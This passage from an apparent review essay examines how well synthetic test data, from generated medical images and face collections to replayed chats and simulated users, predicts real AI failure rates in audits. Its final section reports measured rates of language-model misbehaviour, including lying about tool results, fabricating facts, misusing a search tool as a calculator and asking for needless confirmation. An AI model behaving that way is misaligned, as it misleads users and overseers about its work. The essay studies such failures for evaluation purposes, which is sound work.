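The synthetic failure rate is too low by a factor of 2.5, even though the distributions differ by only 1.5 percentage points. Even an auditor who knew this distance could conclude from a measured rate of 0.20% only that the real rate was between zero and 1.7%. The synthetic rate is guaranteed to be at least half the real rate only if the distance is no more than half the real rate, or 0.25 points in this example.

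Generating more synthetic cases does not correct the estimated failure rate. With a million cases, the standard error would be less than 0.005 points, but the estimate would still be wrong.

If the data holder disclosed that the unusual group makes up 2% of real cases, the auditor could measure the failure rate in each group separately and weight the results by each group's share, which gives an overall rate of 0.50%. But the auditor has to know which group to ask about. In Grampian, nobody had thought in advance to group mammograms by software version.

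*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* notes that generators are less likely to produce outliers, so a fitted generator will often understate the failure rate, as in this example. It can also overstate the rate. In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report one model with an error rate of 21.5% on synthetic bank records and 10.2% on real ones.

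Hoang Thanh and colleagues also derive a narrower limit. They divide the possible cases into small regions and compare the model's errors on real and synthetic cases within each region, so differences that don't affect the model's errors no longer count. However, their main theorem assumes that the synthetic data have the right share of cases in each region, which was not true in the example above.

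Estimating the distance between synthetic and real data requires real data. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) estimated it by sorting real and synthetic images into clusters and comparing how many of each fell into each cluster. The resulting limit was over 50 percentage points in every setting, which was too loose to be useful. The synthetic images still helped the researchers choose between models.

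The test is also biased if the model owner trained its system on data from the same generator, because the system has learned the generator's mistakes and scores better for repeating them. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) recommends testing on data from other, separately trained generators, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

### If the question is known, why not just answer it?

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that synthetic data suit far fewer purposes than their vendors claim. Suppose a data holder releases S̃, a synthetic version of a dataset S. The synthetic data are valid for a user's purposes if f(S̃) is close to f(S) for every analysis f the user cares about.

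Common generators do not guarantee this, and usually neither party knows which properties of the real data the synthetic data preserves. Before release, the data holder can run some analyses on both datasets and compare the answers, but this checks only those analyses. If those analyses include everything the user wants, the data holder already has the real answers and could share them instead.

A data holder can instead tailor the generator to particular analyses. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, in which the Census Bureau protected a chosen set of population statistics. But the existing methods with guarantees cover only fairly simple analyses, such as the share of people with a given combination of characteristics. No generator can be accurate for every analysis and still protect privacy, because an attacker can reconstruct a dataset from enough accurate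 answers. Kulynych and colleagues conclude that synthetic data are suitable for sharing only when the purpose is narrow and settled beforehand. For broad purposes that require correct answers, they recommend secure computing environments or controlled access to the real data.

In an audit, f is the failure rate of a particular model, so the analysis is often known in advance. If the model owner will send its model to a hospital, the hospital can run it on real records and report the failure rate, as hospitals do with MedPerf. A synthetic test set then adds nothing to that figure.

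The argument is weaker when the owner offers its model only over the internet. The hospital then can't measure the model's failure rate on its patients' records without sending them to the owner. A synthetic test set is useful here because the hospital can send it instead of the records. But that doesn't make the synthetic set more accurate, and nobody can check its failure rate against the rate on the real records.

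The hospital could get some evidence by testing models that it can run itself. If it tested five open-weight models on both its real and its synthetic records, and each model's failure rate was nearly the same on both, the synthetic records would be more credible as a test of a sixth model. This evidence would be weaker if the sixth model were much more capable, because it might fail only on unusual cases that the generator left out. Kulynych and colleagues note that one can sometimes prove that accuracy on one analysis carries over to another, but that this is difficult for anything complex.

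Tailoring a generator to an audit is hard because it would have to preserve the features that explain the model's failures, and the auditor is often running the test to find out what those are. *PRISM*, by contrast, is designed for cases where the data holder knows which outcome users want to predict. By default, it allocates 65% of its privacy budget to statistics that link this outcome to the most relevant features, and 20% to the general structure of the data.

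Kulynych and colleagues accept synthetic data for exploration, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses. An auditor can similarly use it to look for kinds of failure, since one realistic case is enough to show that a kind exists. Their analysis excludes simulations built to evaluate models in controlled conditions, so it applies more directly to records generated by a fitted model than to cases built from rules.

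### When synthetic cases beat real ones

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, make the case for synthetic test data. They argue that it can measure a model's performance better than the real test data from which it was made. Their method, 3S Testing, has three steps:

1. Fit a generator to the real test set.
2. Have it produce many cases from a chosen subgroup, or from a population with a different mix of characteristics.
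3. Run the model on these cases and measure how often it is right.

Synthetic cases can improve the estimate by reducing random error, even though the generator has no information beyond the real test set. Suppose only 20 real cases come from a small group in which the model fails 10% of the time. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so an estimate from the generator that is consistently wrong by 3 points would usually be better. With 2,000 real cases, the standard error is 0.67 points and the real data are better. In effect, the generator fills in the small group using patterns from the rest of the data. This works if the group follows those patterns, but not if the model fails there for a reason specific to the group.

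van Breugel and colleagues tested the method on five medical and financial datasets, using a much larger set of real cases as the truth. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the accuracy estimates from 3S Testing were wrong by 11.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 points for the real test set alone. The second figure is puzzlingly high. The comparison includes only groups with at least 100 real cases, where sampling error should average no more than about 4 points, so small samples can't explain most of it. An average error of 11.9 points would also be too large for most audits.

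The results for changed populations are more impressive. The researchers trained seven models on the records of American prostate cancer patients to predict who would die, and then estimated how accurate the models would be for British patients. They took the distribution of a few characteristics from the British data, and a generator fitted to the American data filled in everything else. The estimates were wrong by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 points when the models' accuracy on American patients was used as the estimate. 3S Testing also ranked the models correctly.

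This depends on the assumption that, among people with the same known characteristics, the other features and the outcomes are distributed the same way in both countries. The assumption did not hold when the researchers used only one characteristic from the British data. They also predicted how models trained on Covid-19 patients in southern Brazil would perform in the north. Their predictions were off by 4.5 points on average, compared with 22.6 when they used the southern test data, but the prediction for one model, a neural network, was off by 17.8.

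None of this tested rare failures. In the American cancer data, 94% of patients survived, but the researchers selected equal numbers of patients who lived and died, and did the same with the British data. An error of 2.3 percentage points matters little if a model is wrong 30% of the time, but makes the estimate useless if the model is wrong 0.5% of the time.

The method can also fail for no obvious reason. In one experiment, its error was about 1 point for two groups that each made up 1% of the data, but 17.6 points for a group that made up 9%. The error also depends heavily on the generator. For the largest group, it was 0.3 points with the best generator and 16.3 with another, whose synthetic data was further from the real data by one standard measure (a distance of 0.09, compared with 0.03).

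Van Breugel and colleagues warn users of such errors by fitting several generators and measuring how much the generators' estimates vary. The resulting intervals contained the true value more often than intervals from resampling the real data. For groups with fewer than ten real cases, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and the researchers advise collecting more data. But generators of the same type trained on the same records can all make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is misleading.

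3S Testing addresses a shortage of real cases, but it needs a real test set to start from. An outside auditor could not use it on a hospital's records without the hospital's help. The hospital would have to fit the generator and, to release the results safely, would probably have to add noise, which would introduce errors that these experiments did not measure. The method is therefore best suited to a data holder that already shares its main results and wants a better estimate for a small group, or for a hospital with different patients.

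### Looking real

Developers of synthetic data often ask experts whether they can tell it from real data. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) did this in *Synthetic Hospital* with an open collection of health records for 1,268 imaginary patients, which they built entirely from public material for medical students.

They started with questions in the style of medical licensing exams, each describing a patient. A language model extracted the diagnoses and findings, and software matched them to standard medical codes. The software then combined questions about similar patients who shared a diagnosis. For example, three questions about men in their fifties with diabetes and kidney injury became one 58-year-old patient with three hospital visits. A language model wrote the connecting story after this step, so for most tasks the correct answers did not depend on the story. This is an advantage over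 real hospital charts, which contain only what clinicians wrote down, so when a model's answer differs from the chart, it can be hard to tell which is wrong.

Ten physicians each tried to tell five synthetic records from five real ones. They were right in 53 of 100 judgments, with a 95% interval of 43% to 63%, so they may have been guessing. The researchers had first converted the real charts to the format of the synthetic ones and removed sections that only one kind of record could have, but kept the original clinical wording. This was reasonable, because otherwise the layout would have shown which records were synthetic. However, the study covers only five synthetic patients and tests only whether each record is believable on its own.

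A model could still fail at quite different rates on synthetic and real records. Real charts have missing notes, contradictions and mistakes, none of which Synthetic Hospital deliberately simulates. If a model's worst failures come from relying on an out-of-date medication list, it would look safer on the synthetic records than it would be in a hospital. Physicians might not notice the difference, since a chart without contradictions looks normal.

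The mix of patients also differs, because exam questions favour instructive cases. Park and colleagues warn against treating disease frequencies in their data as estimates for any real population. Circulatory diagnoses are about nine times as common in Synthetic Hospital as in a Synthea cohort designed to resemble the general population. A failure rate averaged over Synthetic Hospital's patients is therefore a rate for exam cases. Some of the original questions may also be in the models' training data.

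A low score on the test is also not necessarily a clinical failure, even though the test has a verifiable answer for every patient. One task is to summarise a patient's chart, and the summary is checked against a list of up to 20 key findings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best of ten models scored 0.55, while seven physicians who did the task for 13 of the patients averaged 0.05. Physicians are unlikely to be that much worse at summarising a chart. Presumably they wrote short summaries and left out findings they thought unimportant, and the test counts those omissions as failures.

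To find out whether Synthetic Hospital produces realistic failures, someone would have to run the same models on real charts. Park and colleagues have already built software that puts real charts into the same format, so differences in layout would not distort the comparison. The main expense would be having physicians determine the correct answers for the real patients.

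## How well do synthetic records and images reproduce real failure rates?

Several research groups have compared how the same AI systems perform on synthetic and real data. Synthetic test sets often ranked the systems, or groups of patients, in roughly the right order, but the failure rates they produced were much less reliable, even when the accuracy figures looked close to those from real data.

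### Nearly the same accuracy

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested a program that looks for Covid-19 in chest CT scans. They trained Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to produce scans from a short description of a patient's age, sex and diagnosis. They then ran the program on 16,761 real slices (cross-sections of a scan) and the same number of synthetic ones with a similar mix of patients.

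The program classified 99.60% of the real slices correctly and 98.69% of the synthetic ones. These accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, but the failure rate was 0.40% on the real slices and 1.31% on the synthetic ones. The multiplicative error, which is the larger rate divided by the smaller, is 3.3. The researchers trained five versions of the program, and allowing for the variation between them, the multiplicative error is roughly between 2 and 5.

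The program's AUC was 0.9996 on the real data and 0.9985 on the synthetic data. It therefore misranked 4 in 10,000 pairs of infected and healthy slices in the real data and 15 in 10,000 in the synthetic data, nearly four times as many, although the paper describes the two AUCs as essentially identical.

The same gap in accuracy would hardly matter for a system that often fails:

| Real failure rate | Synthetic rate if 0.91 points higher | Multiplicative error |
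|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.91% | 1.05 |
| 5% | 5.91% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1.91% | 1.9 |
| 0.4% | 1.31% | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 1.01% | 10 |

Part of the difference in the CT study came from the decision threshold. By default, the program classified a slice as infected at a probability of 0.5. The researchers used other real scans to choose a new threshold of 0.24, which shrank the gap between real and synthetic results by about 45% on two combined measures of accuracy. They advise against choosing the threshold on the synthetic scans, because this would hide the drawbacks of using them.

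### Finding the groups a program fails

The researchers also wanted to know which patients the program works worst for. They divided patients into ten groups by age and sex, seven of which had enough data to rank. They treated a large real set of 71,037 slices as the truth and compared it with a synthetic set of the same size and with the small real set, which represents what an auditor might have.

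The synthetic set ranked the groups exactly as the large real set did, a rank correlation of 1.00. The small real set managed only 0.61. These rankings use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The sizes of the estimates were less impressive:

| Average error in a group's MCC | Groups with under 1,500 slices in the small real set | Larger groups |
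|---|---|---|
| Synthetic set | 0.081 | 0.178 |
| Small real set | 0.183 | 0.070 |

The synthetic scans were therefore better for small groups and worse for larger ones. The cut-off of 1,500 slices represents only roughly 17 people, since the small real set has about 90 slices per patient.

This result comes from one dataset and one generator, and the perfect correlation is based on seven groups. The comparison also favoured the synthetic scans, because the generator learned from 62,829 real slices, which made up 72% of the pool from which the researchers drew both real test sets. The synthetic scans therefore imitated many of the real images they were compared with, and would probably agree less well with scans from a new hospital.

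It is also unclear how well the synthetic patients represented their groups. A separate classifier identified the requested age group in only 37% of the synthetic scans in the large set, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five groups. This may be because chest scans contain little information about age, but if the generator ignored age, its scans could not show much about how age affects failures.

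The method best suits an auditor who has few scans and downloads a generator that someone else trained. Ibrahim and colleagues have published their generator, but they did not test it on patients from another source. They also leave open whether auditors can use synthetic scans to rank different programs, which may matter more to them than ranking groups of patients.

### Two tests with drone images

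*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) ranked different systems. The first test compared how four systems detected road debris in drone photographs. The real set had 76 images. To make the synthetic set, the researchers used an image generator to add debris to real drone photographs, then had people check and label the results. They kept 200 images, with almost the same amount of debris per image as the real set.

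All four systems scored lower on the synthetic images, but their order stayed the same. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came first in both sets and in all 10,000 random resamples of each. The order of the other three was less certain because the differences between them were within sampling error.

The counts of correct and false detections show what kind of failure changed:

| System | Debris missed, real | Debris missed, synthetic | False alarms per image, real | False alarms per image, synthetic |
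|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 39% | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL | 52% | 58% | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything | 63% | 64% | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 59% | 57% | 1.91 | 10.24 |

The synthetic set estimated the share of missed debris to within a factor of about 1.1 for every system, but its false-alarm estimates were off by a factor of 1.7 to 6.6. An auditor who had validated the set only on misses would not have detected the false-alarm errors.

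Synthetic images reproduced real performance less well in the second test, which ran four other detectors of cars, pedestrians and other road users on 1,610 real images from VisDrone, a public collection, and 446 synthetic ones. This time every detector scored higher on the synthetic images. Faster R-CNN ranked first on the real images but last on the synthetic ones, which reversed three of the six pairwise comparisons.

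This is a harsh test, because the synthetic images showed scenes such as fires and illegal fishing and did not copy VisDrone's. The researchers also did not calculate the sampling error, and the four detectors' scores on real images were close together. But the two sets shared the same eight labels, which a buyer might well have assumed was enough.

The synthetic images also differed from real photographs of the same kinds of scene. They had too few small objects, which are generally harder to detect. In the synthetic water-rescue scenes, only 0.35% of the labelled objects were as small as the smallest quarter of those in the real photographs. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real illegal-parking images and in none of the synthetic ones. Zhi and colleagues do not claim that these differences caused the change in ranking.

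### When the image is at fault

A system can fail on a synthetic image because the image is bad. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports that a skin cancer classifier recognised fewer generated melanomas than real ones, missing 167 of the 1,000 generated images. The paper uses this result to evaluate the generator, and treats the 83.3% that were recognised as evidence that the images preserve signs of the disease. An auditor testing the classifier would count the same 167 images as missed cancers. A dermatologist would have to judge whether those images look like melanoma to settle which interpretation is right.

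With real lesions, a biopsy can settle the diagnosis. A generated lesion has only the label that someone gave the generator.

Comparing groups can partly avoid this problem if the generator is equally inaccurate for all of them. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) compared three skin cancer classifiers' detection rates between groups and found similar patterns on real and generated images. This supports using generated images to find which groups a classifier performs worst on, but not to measure how many cancers it misses.

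### A test written by a competitor

Search engines give an example of bias towards particular systems. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied entries to a 2023 search competition. People wrote 51 of the 82 test queries, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older language model, wrote 13. Human experts and GPT-4 each judged how relevant the search results were.

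Systems tended to score higher on the synthetic queries, which were longer than the human ones and may have been easier. The choice of judge made a bigger difference. The researchers scored systems using NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results are near the top. They estimate that GPT-4's judgments raised scores by about 0.21 and that queries written by GPT-4 raised them by about 0.06.

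Systems built on GPT models gained most when GPT-4 had written the queries or judged the results, but the extra gain from GPT-4's judging was small: 0.03 on MAP and indistinguishable from zero on NDCG. GPT-4 was mostly lenient towards all systems, and the rankings agreed moderately to strongly with those from human queries and judgments. The size of the favouritism is still uncertain because the evidence comes from 31 synthetic queries in one competition.

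Auditors should avoid using the model they are testing, or a closely related one, to write the test. If the test compares two companies' systems, a generator from a third company is safer.

### Faces and rare errors

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. At a border, false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, must be very rare. Setting the threshold therefore requires knowing how alike the most similar strangers look, and data on average pairs of strangers is almost no help with that.

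Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, set a threshold at which 0.10% of pairs of different synthetic people matched. At this threshold, the false match rates on two collections of real faces were 0.0007% and 0.0005%. The synthetic estimate was about 140 and 200 times these real rates.

An overestimate leads to a threshold that is too strict. With a threshold from another synthetic collection, Syn-Multi-PIE, the software rejected 28% of genuine pairs in the more varied of the two real collections. The error can also go the other way. When Apila applied the first threshold to Syn-Multi-PIE, 2.39% of pairs of different people matched, 24 times the intended rate. The study used one small model, so other software might be less sensitive.

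Rankings held up better in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 synthetic collections with seven real ones on 24 models. The two best synthetic collections, MorphFace and Vec2Face, ranked the models much as the real ones did, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, roughly the same as among the real collections. But at a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000, estimates from these two collections of the share of genuine pairs a model rejects were off by 11 to 12 percentage points on average.

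Most of the other collections ranked the models less accurately, and one ranked them closer to reverse order, with a correlation of −0.52. Syn-Multi-PIE had a correlation of 0.03, no better than a random ranking. *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2021) had introduced Syn-Multi-PIE as a good substitute that often gave error rates and rankings similar to those from real images. A synthetic set that worked for one group of models may therefore need checking again for later ones.

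A synthetic collection whose images are statistically closer to real ones does not necessarily rank models more accurately. By the measure Borsukiewicz and colleagues used, the CemiFace collection was closer to most of the real collections than MorphFace or Vec2Face, but it ranked the models less well, with a correlation of 0.65.

Synthetic faces can also show which groups a system treats differently. Forensic examiners use likelihood ratios to tell a court how much more probable a similarity score is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) used 4,991 synthetic people and found that a single method of calculating these ratios overstated the evidence for some ethnic groups and understated it for others. The two extremes differed by a factor of about 5.6.

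On one collection of real faces, the corresponding factor was between 6 and 15, depending on the software. On another, with cleaner images, it was between 1.6 and 2.3. Two generators given the same descriptions of people also produced different factors, 5 to 9 for one and 2.3 to 3 for the other. The generators made the faces in some groups too similar, which makes false matches more likely. With one generator, Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African faces as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones.

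He concludes that synthetic faces reliably show the direction of the bias but not its size. The real data support this for white faces, which had by far the fewest false matches, and for Indian faces, which had more than average. The evidence for Black faces is weaker. Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate in the synthetic test, but Black faces had 0.72 times the average in one real collection and 1.63 times in the other.

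In one case, synthetic faces did almost as well as real ones. Geradts used synthetic surveillance images to set up the conversion from scores to likelihood ratios, then applied it to real surveillance images of 130 people. The conversion gave misleading evidence in 0.5% of pairs, the same rate as a conversion based on the real images. This result required an extra step that adjusts each score using a set of comparison faces. Geradts chose the combination after trying several, so he wants it confirmed on other data.

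### Records that pass the usual checks

Makers of synthetic health records usually check that each variable has the right distribution and that a model trained on the synthetic records predicts well on real ones. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) shows that records can pass both checks and still be wrong for particular groups of patients.

Researchers used four generators to make synthetic copies of a cohort of 50,000 adults, 4% of whom had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. All four reproduced the overall distributions, although two produced too little variation in blood pressure and body mass index. The researchers then trained a standard risk model on each synthetic cohort and compared its predictions with outcomes in the original cohort. They summarised the comparison with a slope, which is 1 when predicted and actual risks rise at the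 same rate.

With the best generator, the slope was off by 0.05 in the whole cohort, less than the 0.07 for a model trained on the original data. But when the researchers split the cohort into five groups by how disadvantaged people's neighbourhoods were, the slope was off by 0.15 to 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the original data. With another generator, it was off by as much as 0.99.

The synthetic records also contained relationships that did not exist in the original data. When an algorithm searched each synthetic cohort for direct links between variables, typically more than half of the links it found were spurious.

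The researchers knew the true relationships because the original cohort was itself a simulation. They did not test an AI system on the synthetic records, so the evidence about failure rates is indirect. But a system's failures depend on how symptoms, risks and outcomes are related within a group of patients, and the generators did not reproduce these relationships correctly.

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2026) warn that a synthetic medical image can score well on standard measures of realism and still contain an anatomically impossible structure. Their software reports, among other things, the share of synthetic images that break at least one anatomical rule. For health records, Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* that seven generators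 had trouble producing only medically possible data.

Records generated from rules can omit failures or make them too rare. In *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (2019), Chen, Chun and colleagues examined 1.2 million simulated Massachusetts residents generated by Synthea. None of those who had a hip or knee replacement had complications, compared with 2.9% of real patients in the state. Of 409 simulated admissions for a flare-up of chronic lung disease, 0.7% ended in death within 30 days, compared with 7% in reality.

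The Synthea records contained no complications after hip replacement because the simulator followed clinical guidelines, which describe what should happen. An auditor could not have used those records to measure how often an AI system misses such complications. This evidence concerns outcomes of care, not errors by an AI system, and Synthea may have improved since.

Synthetic records have done better at reproducing the results of ordinary medical studies. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* repeated five hospital studies on synthetic versions of their data and estimated the real results reasonably accurately. The review *Synthetic data in health care* adds that the match could be closer when there were many records for each variable. Such studies mostly measure averages over many patients, which depend little on the unusual records that generators tend to miss.

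### Why rankings survive more often than rates

Synthetic data can overstate or understate a system's real failure rate. Odd textures or unconvincing lesions can make a system fail more often than it would on real images, while leaving out small objects, complications and contradictions makes the test too easy. One synthetic set can have both problems, and without real data an auditor cannot tell which is larger. The auditor therefore cannot apply a fixed correction to the synthetic failure rate or treat it as an upper or lower limit on the real one.

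A ranking can be right even when every rate is wrong. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) points out that a consistent comparison of models asks less of synthetic data than accurate results do. Suppose two systems have real failure rates p₁ and p₂, and the synthetic set shifts them by b₁ and b₂. The difference that the auditor measures is

(p₁ + b₁) − (p₂ + b₂) = (p₁ − p₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

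If synthetic data shifts two systems' measured failure rates by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same. Much of the grading error cancels in this way when AILuminate compares two systems. Synthetic data puts the systems in the wrong order only if it raises the measured failure rate of the better system, relative to the other's, by more than the real gap between them.

The same reasoning applies to scores and explains both drone results. On road debris, Gemini led the next system by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score fell by 0.08 on the synthetic images, while the others fell by between 0.10 and 0.21, so it stayed ahead. On VisDrone, Faster R-CNN led RF-DETR by only 1.3 points out of 100. Its score rose by 5.9 points on the synthetic images, while RF-DETR's rose by 20.0, so RF-DETR moved ahead.

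RF-DETR led the other detector by 12.8 points on the synthetic test but was slightly behind on real images. A buyer who chose it based on the synthetic test would have lost little, because the real gap was small. The error would have been more serious in a published audit, which would have reported a large lead for the slightly worse detector.

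## How well do written prompts, simulated users and public chats predict language model failures?

An outside auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot misbehaves rarely has real conversations to test it on. The auditor can instead write prompts, replay conversations that people have agreed to publish, or use a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the part of a person. Several groups have compared these substitutes with real use and found that auditors can use them to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but that the estimated rates are often wrong by a factor of two or more. Simulated users also tend to make a system look more successful than it is with people.

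### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI holds its users' conversations, so it can check a forecast against what later happened. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
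3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the method cannot show how a user would have responded to that reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

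The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, including disallowed content (such as hate speech) and deception (such as lying about what a tool had returned). GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files. The "real" rates therefore reflect only part of how people use these models.

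OpenAI has started using simulated deployment in its safety reviews, alongside targeted tests and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

### Will a failure become more or less common?

The researchers compared Deployment Simulation, which uses a random sample of real users' prompts, with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already reports when it releases a model. The prompts in Challenging Prompts also come from real users, but OpenAI picked them because they had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison therefore provides no direct evidence about prompts that an auditor writes from scratch.

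When the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 27 changes, Deployment Simulation was correct in 20 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremist content. All four models had a measured failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the test showed no change while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10 on large changes and the leading method scores 9, a much smaller gap than when extremism is included.

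Failure rates on hard prompts are also a poor guide to how often a failure happens in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in response to 15.9% of the relevant hard prompts but in only 0.038% of real replies, a rate about 400 times lower. The size of a change on hard prompts can be misleading too. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate on these prompts fell by a factor of nearly eight, while the real rate fell by a factor of about two.

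A company that knows its past failure rates can try to convert one kind of rate into the other. For each kind of content, the researchers fitted the line

log q = α log x + β

where x is a model's failure rate on the hard prompts and q is its real rate. They had only three earlier models from which to estimate the two constants, and some of the results were poor. For non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 11.4. Deployment Simulation predicted 12.0. An outside auditor could not even fit the line without the owner's past rates.

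### How common will it be?

Deployment Simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. But some failures are always far more common than others, so assuming that each new model would fail as often as the last would also produce a high correlation.

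For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was no better overall than this assumption of no change. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the results, as rates per 100,000 replies, with the multiplicative error of each forecast.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error if no change |
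|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method gave good warning that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It did badly on calculator hacking (using a search tool as a calculator), forecasting a lower rate than the previous model's when the actual rate tripled.

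For 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation's prediction was closer to the actual rate than the assumption of no change. The same was true for only 3 of the 9 behaviours whose rates were steadier. The method is therefore most useful for behaviours whose rates change more, but nobody knows beforehand which ones those will be.

The overall verdict also depends on how the researchers scored the forecasts. If p is the forecast and K of N real replies fail, the score is

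−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. This score gives most weight to common failures. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and the forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5. Yet the error on fabricated facts cost about 40 times as much, because the behaviour is 70 times as common. A reader who cares mainly about disallowed content could reasonably set the deception results aside, but on disallowed content alone the two sets of forecasts come out almost level.

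The researchers registered their forecasts publicly, which makes the results more credible, although they made changes after the first registration. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved their software and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Afterwards they corrected two mistakes that had made their method look better than it was. This cut the number of content types on which it beat Challenging Prompts at forecasting rates from 8 of 9 to 6 of 9, and they no longer count that comparison as a confirmed prediction.

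### Why the worst forecasts failed

A forecast can go wrong because people start having different conversations, or because the simulated system differs from the real one. The researchers separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on the starts of its own real conversations. Let r(X→Y) be the failure rate when model X replies to conversations that began with model Y. Then

real rate / forecast = [real rate / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)]

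The first ratio on the right measures the error from the simulated system, since the model and the conversations are the same. The second measures the effect of using older conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the simulated system. If that system had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this, which may improve the forecasts, but their test of the method produced the 21-fold error. An outside auditor would find it harder than OpenAI to reproduce the conditions ChatGPT's users get, because a model reached through a developer's interface may lack ChatGPT's standing instructions, filters and search tool.

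The problem is harder for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites, and the evaluator can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

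A judge model then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had all this help, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, about chance, compared with 11.6% without the help. Failure rates were also similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, which matters because tests of synthetic health records have shown that looking real is not enough. But the simulation relied on internal code and records that an outside auditor would not have.

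### Finding new kinds of failure

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not predict it. The researchers later had GPT-5.1 reply to older conversations, and an automated search of the replies found the behaviour. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common failure, which the researchers already knew existed.

For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. To turn this into a limit on the rate, they assumed that the search catches any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new behaviours. The limit θ is then the rate at which

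P[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] = 0.05 / 10

With N = 700,000, this happens when about 20 cases are expected, so θ is 20/700,000, or about 0.003%. The rule of three would give a limit seven times lower, but it applies only if the search finds every case. Neither limit holds if the search always misses a subtle kind of deception.

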